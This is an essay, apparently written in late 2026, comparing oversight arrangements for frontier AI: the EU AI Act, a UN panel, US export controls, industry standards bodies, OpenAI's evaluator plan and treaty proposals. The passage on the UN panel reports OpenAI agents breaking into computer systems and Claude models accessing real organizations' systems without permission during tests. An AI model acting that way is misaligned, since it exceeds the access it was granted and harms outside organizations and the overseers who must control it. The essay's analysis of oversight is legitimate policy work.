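On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Trust is supposed to encourage costly decisions like this, but it's unclear how much it influenced this one. Trustees have no formal power to order or forbid a delay. They do advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA, and they can replace most of the directors to whom Amodei answers. These powers are consistent with the trustees having pressed for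 the delay, supported it when Amodei suggested it, or simply heard about it.

Even if the trustees did encourage the delay, it would not be much of a test of the Trust, because the chief executive wanted it too. A real test would be a delay that the Trust wanted and management opposed. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, yet the company then delayed training on its own. Management could reverse that decision just as quickly, and outsiders would have no more of a vote on the reversal than they had on the delay.

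### Who decides in the European Union

The companies are planning their own standards body, which has no record yet. The European Union has gone further with public oversight. Its 2024 AI Act created several bodies, but the European Commission makes the decisions on frontier models through its AI Office, which is not an independent agency.

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

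The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The AI Office has to consult it before testing a model, but does not need its approval. The Commission selects the independent experts who make up the scientific panel. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The Commission must inform the Board before using its powers in response, but it can also decide to do nothing, in which case the model stays on the market.

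This design avoids the kind of deadlock that arose over genetically modified crops, because the Commission can act against a particular model without a vote of national governments. If the Commission ignores a written alert from a panel of experts, it also can't easily claim that the member states left it no choice, provided that outsiders eventually learn about the alert.

A developer can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Someone who thinks the Commission was wrong not to act against a model will find it much harder to get a court to hear the case. The Commission therefore has more reason to worry about acting without enough evidence than about waiting too long, even though waiting could be more dangerous.

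The main duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge its record. A case would normally begin with requests for documents and might continue with tests and negotiations before the Commission ordered anything.

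National authorities, which supervise most other kinds of AI system, started slowly. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that only three of the 27 member states had named both of their required authorities by early 2025, ahead of a deadline that August. Technical standards were also late, and the EU extended some deadlines to the end of 2027. Rost wrote in early 2026 that most of the Act's bodies were not yet operating. These delays do less damage to the oversight of frontier models than to that of, for example, software that screens job applicants, because the Commission has a direct role in overseeing frontier models.

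### A UN panel that can only publish

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess evidence but are not supposed to prescribe policies, and the panel has no power to stop anything a developer does.

On September 21, 2026, the panel published its first thematic brief, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into computer systems. The company's engineers took two months, from May to July, to recognize the importance of the first signs, and the brief came about two months later. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned against taking comfort in OpenAI's success in stopping these agents, because more capable ones might be harder to control.

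The panel could not have shortened the first two months, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records and OpenAI's engineers had misread it. A faster panel might have published in August instead of September, which would have helped other companies look for similar problems but would not have affected this incident. To catch an incident like this in May, an outside body would need people inside the company who could read those records. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators that kind of access.

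Publicity can still change what companies do. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had accessed real organizations' systems without permission. The search followed a rival's disclosure rather than the panel's brief, so it is evidence for publishing incidents in general and only indirectly for having a UN panel.

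### Nineteen days under export controls

The fastest public decision came from a single government department, which did not have to convene a board and had no company nominees who could delay it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

People agree on little besides the speed. Congress wrote export-control law mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, so the law contains no test for whether a model is safe enough to sell. An executive order that month had called for voluntary government testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information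 about the testing framework.

Because the criteria and the reasons are in dispute, outsiders can't tell whether the department withdrew the two models for 19 days because of a real danger, which Anthropic then fixed, or by mistake. The department acted much like the imaginary board chair who could halt any model by telephone and never had to explain why. Such decisions are also hard to challenge in court, because export-control law exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

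OpenAI's six directors explained themselves as badly in 2023 as the department did, so it would be unfair to conclude that only single authorities are unaccountable. The department also didn't need secrecy to act quickly. It could have acted on June 12 and published its reasons, apart from any classified details, a week later.

### One researcher's ratings

Rost's April 2026 paper rates six oversight arrangements on the same six criteria, using a four-point scale: strong, adequate, strained or failing. Legitimacy means the people bound by a decision get reasons they could accept. Accountability follows Bovens's definition. Corrigibility means outsiders can correct or halt an AI system. Non-domination means the people affected can contest decisions. Subsidiarity means the right level of government decides, and resilience means one failure does not bring down the whole arrangement.

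| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software used in US criminal sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
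| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The British institute is answerable but lacks power. It tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds, but companies choose whether to give it access, and it cannot block a release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. The US regulator of medical devices does better because it can order recalls and lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on which changes will need a new review.

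Rost made all 36 judgments alone, using his own framework, and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline ones. He rated the companies "strained" for corrigibility because they can correct their own systems, but he concedes that "failing" would be defensible. Someone who counted Anthropic's Trust as a forum might argue for a more favorable accountability rating, since the paper rates the companies' commitments as a group and doesn't rate any company's board separately. Rost wants independent raters to repeat the exercise, as larger projects that compare governments already do.

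The ratings are also coarse. European AI law and American sentencing software get identical ratings, although the first is a single law covering many countries and the second is a patchwork of state decisions that no national body monitors. The arrangements with the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest rules, so the table can't show whether capable AI is hard to oversee or whether governments haven't tried very hard yet. Rost acknowledges this and offers his patterns as hypotheses.

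Part of the last row is now out of date. Rost wrote that no institution could make a frontier company withdraw a model, but two months later the Commerce Department made one do so. Under his framework, that action would probably score higher on corrigibility than on accountability.

A bigger gap for anyone designing an oversight body is that none of the six questions covers how long a decision takes. Nuclear inspections are rated "strong" for accountability, even though Rost notes that the consequences for Iran took decades. An arrangement could rate well on all six questions and still make every decision after the model has been released.

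## Proposals for national and industry oversight bodies

In the summer of 2026, three of the companies that a new oversight body would oversee proposed designs for one. OpenAI published its plan on June 2, Anthropic published its plan on June 10, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published his in July. By September, the three companies were planning their own oversight body. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, several bills in Congress would require audits, testing before release or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

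Six questions are useful for comparing the plans: who sits on the body, who decides, what happens if nobody decides, who can overrule the decision, who funds the body, and who is accountable for the result.

### A government agency that can block releases

Amodei based his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground it later. The essay came out in June alongside a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government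 agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

Most of the people a bad release would hurt have no say in any AI company, which is a good reason to let a government decide whether a model is released. A developer that holds back a risky model on its own also loses customers to rivals that don't, and a government agency can prevent this by applying one rule to all developers. If the agency approves a dangerous model, the public knows which office to question.

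Events since June have strengthened the argument. ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own plan for minimum federal standards, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The export-control action against Anthropic had already shown that the government could do this without a new agency. If the government is going to stop models anyway, published criteria would be an improvement. Amodei wants to limit the power to his four risks and protect it against political favoritism, but he doesn't specify the protections.

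He also leaves unclear whether a release is blocked or allowed by default. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it. A power to "block or deter" a release could work the same way, or it could let a developer go ahead unless the agency objects in time. In the earlier example with nine members, the choice of default alone changed the expected loss about fourfold.

The FAA's record is a warning about relying on the agency alone. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane the next day, the European Union's regulator a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA acted quickly for a regulator, but it had the most information about the plane and still acted after two foreign agencies.

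### Queues, China and the president

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks predicted there would be long queues for testing and that China would gain an advantage because it would not accept the same limits.

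He is right that queues can grow surprisingly fast. Suppose the agency has one team, each test takes two weeks, and developers submit 20 models a year at random times. If *T* is the length of a test and *ρ* is the share of the time the team is busy, the average wait before a test begins is

W = T · ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

With 20 models a year, the team is busy 77% of the time and the average wait is a little over three weeks. With 25 models, it is busy 96% of the time and the wait eventually grows to 25 weeks. A second team would cut that wait to about two days. So an agency that Congress funds for an average year would hold up releases badly unless it had spare testers. They would cost far less than the delays, although the agency would have to hire them away from AI companies that pay more.

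Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. That doesn't answer Sacks, because labeling does not delay a release. Kahn's better argument is that the United States won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material quite strictly. How much a few weeks' delay would help China depends on how far ahead American companies are, which neither man estimates.

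Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The term can also mean that an overseer goes soft on the companies it oversees. An agency could have both problems if it were strict with newcomers and lenient with the firms it knows. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic favors exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets. These would protect a startup only until it crossed the threshold. It would then face the same tests as Anthropic, with far fewer people to handle them.

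Political control is the hardest objection to answer. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and since then every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Gadinis points out that rival plans have the same problem. Senator John Thune wants an office with the power to block releases, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet department exists, but under either plan the president could dismiss the official in charge at will. Housing the agency in a different department would not help much, because without independent agencies a supervisor's posture "will always track the party in power", as Lawfare puts it.

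A president could therefore order the agency to approve a donor's model or block a critic's. Amodei's outside testers offer some protection if the law requires the agency to publish their findings and its reasons for any decision that goes against them. A court could then overturn a decision that had no basis in the tests. But while a developer whose model was blocked would have a strong reason to sue, few people would be able to challenge an approval.

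On November 10, Australia's government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies that could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. The list does not include a requirement to get approval before a release. The government has not yet specified which companies the rules would cover or when they would take effect.

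### A standards body that the industry pays for

Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of its funding, because testing takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

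The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the method had proved reliable, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

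Hassabis does not say who would deem it necessary. He does not specify a number of seats, a voting rule or an appeals procedure, or say whether the companies would sit on the board. It is also unclear who would decide to end the voluntary stage. If the developers had to agree, any of them could keep the tests voluntary by finding fault with the method, much as governments in Scharpf's joint-decision trap held on to their vetoes.

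The 30-day deadline raises a similar problem. While review is voluntary, a developer can release its model on day 31 whether or not the body has finished. Once a pass is compulsory, an unfinished review should delay the release, unless the rules treat a missed deadline as a pass, as ICANN's contract with the .org registry did.

Press coverage has filled some of these gaps with details that are not in Hassabis's essay. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Two months later, Gadinis wrote that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official. Hassabis names no agency. He wrote of "coordinating a slowdown", which could mean ordering one or only inviting rivals to a meeting, but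 Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) described a body that would slow the industry if needed.

### Separating the standards from the money

In a Council on Foreign Relations article on a FINRA for AI, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy say they think the model is reasonable but leaves five questions open. One is whether a body funded by the industry can be independent of it. Another is how the body would protect what it learned, since early access to every frontier model would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. They also doubt that allied governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy.

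Oversight bodies also face practical problems with access, staffing and measurement. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, so even independent evaluators see only what the developer allows. Developers also employ most of the people able to do the testing. There is no settled science of measuring what a frontier model can do. A certificate describes a model on the day of the test, and the developer may change the model a week later.

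Their remedy is to split the work into three parts, each with its own source of money.

| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards group | Only neutral sources outside the industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Testing the models | Institutions such as RAND, working with civil-liberties groups | Not stated |

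They would also put several years of funding and guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, into a single agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

Because the Council on Foreign Relations plan splits the work among a standards group, toolmakers and testers, a company that disliked a strict definition of "safe" could not cut the budget of the people who wrote it. However, the split would also spread responsibility more widely. If a model passed and then caused serious harm, the testers could blame the definition, the standards group could blame the tools, and the toolmakers could say they had built what the others asked for. Published definitions and results would at least let an outsider work out where the mistake was, which is harder when one body does everything in private. A larger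 problem is that the plan gives nobody the job of stopping a model that fails.

Giving that job to a private body would be legally risky, as FINRA's dispute with Alpine Securities showed. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA already enforces federal law without officers appointed as the Constitution requires. The Cato Institute adds that the label "AI FINRA" groups together writing rules, auditing, investigating and punishing, which raise different constitutional questions. The safest arrangement would be for the private body to test models and a public official to issue any order. But the president can dismiss that official, and so would again have final control.

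### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that their talks had begun before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on September 12.

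Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. They lost that option when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they then decided to proceed without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The name Standards Authority for Frontier AI was tentative, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. By early December, the companies had not confirmed a launch.

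Stan writes that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them. FINRA can punish stockbrokers because most of them have to belong to it. A developer expelled by the Authority could keep selling its models, and one that never joined would not have to follow its rules. The Authority's certificate might still matter if large customers, insurers or governments refused to use or insure a model without one.

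Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. Three competitors on a board might watch one another closely, since each would gain from exposing another's shortcuts. But they all benefit from rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

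Antitrust law makes the plan riskier. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

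The antitrust risk depends on what the Authority does. The government's 2014 guidance on sharing cyber threat information is a useful precedent for exchanging technical warnings, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. A common test is therefore fairly safe. An agreement not to release models that fail the test is much riskier, and an oversight body exists to make this kind of decision, so an industry body faces the most risk when it does that job.

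Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he thinks that regulation combined with an exemption would help the big companies keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. That may be true, but a company that has to prove it in court could spend years doing so. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

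Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that losing federal oversight left the companies more exposed to antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The court held that antitrust law applied, partly because no agency could review the exchange's action. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commission rates because the SEC supervised those rates. A federal overseer would not guarantee the Authority the same protection, but without one the Authority looks more like the exchange in *Silver*.

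Gadinis offers a way to make a private body more independent without putting it under the president. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, and insiders ran it for about 25 years. The committee changed after the SEC refused to recognize its rules. From 2001 its board members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

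This arrangement is a good way to decide who sits on the board, and it prevents any single government from rewriting a standard it dislikes. It is less helpful for decisiveness. The reform took 28 years and needed an outsider with something to withhold. Accounting boards also don't have to stop anything within days, and even with a standard for testing models, somebody would still have to act on a bad result.

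### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. Congress would fund it, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make the final decision, and would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

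One advantage of the blueprint is that the developer stays responsible for what it releases. A developer that releases a model against CAISI's advice can't say that the government approved it, whereas under Amodei's plan it could say so if the agency had approved the model by mistake. The blueprint also avoids giving one office the power to censor a new technology while the tests for it are still unreliable. Because CAISI would give no orders, a president who controlled it could also do less damage.

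Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, critiqued the blueprint line by line in a paper with the same title. She thinks the "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory without the power to withhold permission. Publicity might be enough for ordinary risks, but it is the weakest part of the design for a catastrophe, because neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit can undo the harm.

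Liability is also a weak deterrent because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $5 billion. If releasing the model is worth $10 billion to the company, it gains by going ahead, even though the expected harm is twice that amount. Khan also notes that OpenAI states liability only as a principle, with no standard of care and no rule about who could sue.

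The deadline matters most when CAISI is busy. If it can finish 20 evaluations a year and developers submit 25 models, at least five are released without a completed review, and a developer with something to hide could submit its model in a busy month. The deadline removes Sacks's queue only by letting the models at the back skip the test. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions OpenAI's wish to build a new industry of private assessors, which developers would hire and pay. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the work, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest.

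She also worries about timing. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a day, but the tests and assessors meant to replace them would need years. If Congress acted before those were ready, there would be a period with neither. If California's legislature creates a power to order emergency shutdowns, that would presumably be lost too, and neither the evaluator nor any state could stop a model.

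### Letting developers choose their overseer

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a market of overseers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards and audit the developers that chose it. Developers would not have to join, but those that were certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. The commission could revoke the license of an overseer that ignored violations.

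Amodei would also allow private testers, but in his plan the government keeps the power to block a release. Under Ball's framework, the overseer controls only the legal protection, so a developer that fails an audit can still release its model but would face any lawsuits without that protection.

Competition among overseers helps with deadlock, because a developer can go to another overseer if one's board can't agree. But the developer can also go to another after a refusal, so the effect on safety depends on whether the rules treat refusal and deadlock differently. Suppose there are five overseers, and each independently has a 10% chance of certifying a dangerous model, a 70% chance of refusing it and a 20% chance of reaching no decision.

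| When the developer may try another overseer | Chance that no overseer decides | Chance that the dangerous model gets a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 10% |
| Only if the last one reached no decision | 0.03% | 12.5% |
| After a refusal or no decision | 0.03% | 41% |

Letting developers leave an overseer that is deadlocked, but not one that has refused approval, removes nearly all the deadlock and reduces safety only slightly. Letting developers switch overseers freely quadruples the error rate because they then need only one approval, which is also why Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchies accepted more bad projects. A shared register of refusals would let the commission stop developers from switching after a refusal.

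This does not stop a developer from picking the most lenient overseer at the start, a problem credit-rating agencies also had. Ball's answer is the threat that a lenient overseer will lose its license. Suppose such an overseer saves a developer $50 million a year, but the developer would lose legal protection worth $2 billion if the overseer's license were revoked. The developer should then avoid that overseer if the yearly chance of revocation is above 2.5%.

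The threat works only if the developer believes the commission would carry it out, which is doubtful when there are so few frontier developers. Five developers might support only two or three overseers. The commission might hesitate to revoke one overseer's license because doing so could strip much of the industry of its protection. An overseer with two customers could also lose half its income over one strict decision. Competition would probably work better for ordinary AI products, which have hundreds of developers, than at the frontier. Assigning overseers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but it would also remove the choice that competition depends on.

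### What the plans leave open

The plans describe tests in more detail than votes, deadlines and appeals. In the table, "not stated" means that the information does not appear in the published proposal or, for the Standards Authority, in the press coverage.

| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority | OpenAI's evaluator | Ball's licensed overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
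| Who sits | Not stated | Technical experts and open-source representatives; others not stated | Not stated | A director and staff, with no board mentioned | Staff of private bodies |
| Who decides on a release | The government | The developer at first, later the body; voting rule not stated | Not stated | The developer | The developer; the overseer decides only on the certificate |
| If nobody decides | Not stated | Release can go ahead at first; later not stated | Not stated | Release can go ahead | Release can go ahead without legal protection |
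| Who can overrule | Not stated | A federal overseer, not named | No government body; otherwise not stated | Nobody needs to, since the advice isn't binding | The commission can revoke a license |
| Who pays | Not stated | Mostly the industry | Not stated | Congress | Presumably the developers |
| Who answers, and to whom | Not stated | The body, to its federal overseer | Not stated | The director, to a cabinet member; the developer, to the public and the courts | The overseer, to the commission |

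## Proposals for an international body and the question of the veto

An American agency can hold back an American model but has no power over a Chinese one. Governments that restrain their own developers will want to know that others are doing the same, and an international body could check. Governments would first have to agree on who can outvote whom, which they failed to do in 1946 when they tried to control atomic weapons.

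### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

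Baruch also wanted to punish countries that broke the rules. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto its decisions, but his plan would not have let them veto this punishment. He thought a veto would let a country break its promise and then block its own punishment.

The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first, destroying existing ones within three months, and keeping the veto. The United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the UN, so Soviet leaders expected to lose any important vote. Baruch's plan would also have sent inspectors into a closed country while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union was already trying to build its own bomb, so a different voting rule might not have saved the plan.

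In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Dean Acheson, who had led the American study on which Baruch based his plan, thought the punishment clause added nothing and would almost certainly put the Soviets off. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, whatever the voting rule. Acheson wanted inspections mainly to give other countries early warning. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had accepted that inspectors could do their everyday work without being subject to a veto, though it still insisted on a veto over punishment.

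The plan's failure illustrates a dilemma. Countries may refuse to join a body that can outvote them, but a body in which each of them has a veto may be unable to act. Suppose a body without vetoes would stop 90% of the dangerous projects in its member countries, but countries with 60% of all dangerous projects stay out. It would stop 36% of the total. A body with vetoes that every country joined, but that stopped only 30% of dangerous projects, would be about equally bad. The body without vetoes may also become less effective, because developers can move their projects to countries that didn't join.

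### The calls of 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organization that could enable coordinated action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies later urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Governments would have to settle who decides when a slowdown is needed, since neither OpenAI nor the employees can.

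*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a joint statement signed on September 21 by 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

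The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Without the United States and China, the institution would have no authority over most frontier developers. Governments can still sign, so those absent in September have not necessarily refused. But two days before the launch, President Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

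The statement contains no voting rule or list of members. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it also creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, one of the statement's two initiators, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's Board ruled on Iran's case by majority vote but had to leave penalties to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. If the leaders want the same arrangement for AI, they would be accepting something close to what the Soviet Union wanted in late 1946.

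An institution that only calls meetings should be easier to join than one that punishes. A government loses little by attending, even if it expects to be outvoted. The drawback is that its meetings might achieve nothing.

On October 13, a group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a narrower body, which would set standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking. The call has 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The signatories want developers to report every containment failure to the body, which would keep a register and eventually make the reports public. Their three recommendations don't include a voting rule either.

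The scientists do propose that, by default, developers keep these models cut off from outside networks at first. The body would then standardize safe ways of giving the models more access. If its members could not agree on a standard, a developer following the scientists' advice would keep its model offline. Deadlock would therefore set developers back but be fairly safe for everyone else. The register should also need few votes, since members can record a failure without agreeing on what to do about it.

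Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential threat. Even if he is right, a register of engineering failures could be useful, as one is in aviation.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objects that the leaders are wasting time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which the companies could carry on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws with prison sentences or billion-dollar fines. Governments could do that while they negotiate, but national enforcement would leave each government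 unsure what the others were doing.

In November, France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the leaders' statement and commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared tests would make a threshold easier to define, but governments would still have to decide what happens when a model crosses it.

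### A council with two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty that does specify who decides. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) is likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. They want to halt progress toward it, possibly for decades.

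The draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval, and smaller ones do not.

An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve inspections of suspected secret sites and appoint a director-general to head the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The technical body would track chips, monitor training and classify research. The Council could act only by consensus, and each of its members could veto the technical body's decisions.

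Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a pause by either country would achieve little unless the other paused too. They also want few members on the Council because each extra veto makes the agreement harder to change. If each member independently has a 90% chance of supporting a necessary change, the chance that all of them support it is 81% with two members, 59% with five, and 35% with ten.

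The effect of the two vetoes depends on the default for each decision.

| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run does not start |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | The Council | No inspection takes place |
| Keep an emergency rule for more than 30 days | The Council | The old rule returns |
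| Appoint a director-general | The Council | The post presumably stays empty |

The vetoes therefore make the agreement strict about training runs that developers declare but lenient about secret ones. A government hiding a data center could veto an inspection of it, which is what Baruch wanted to prevent.

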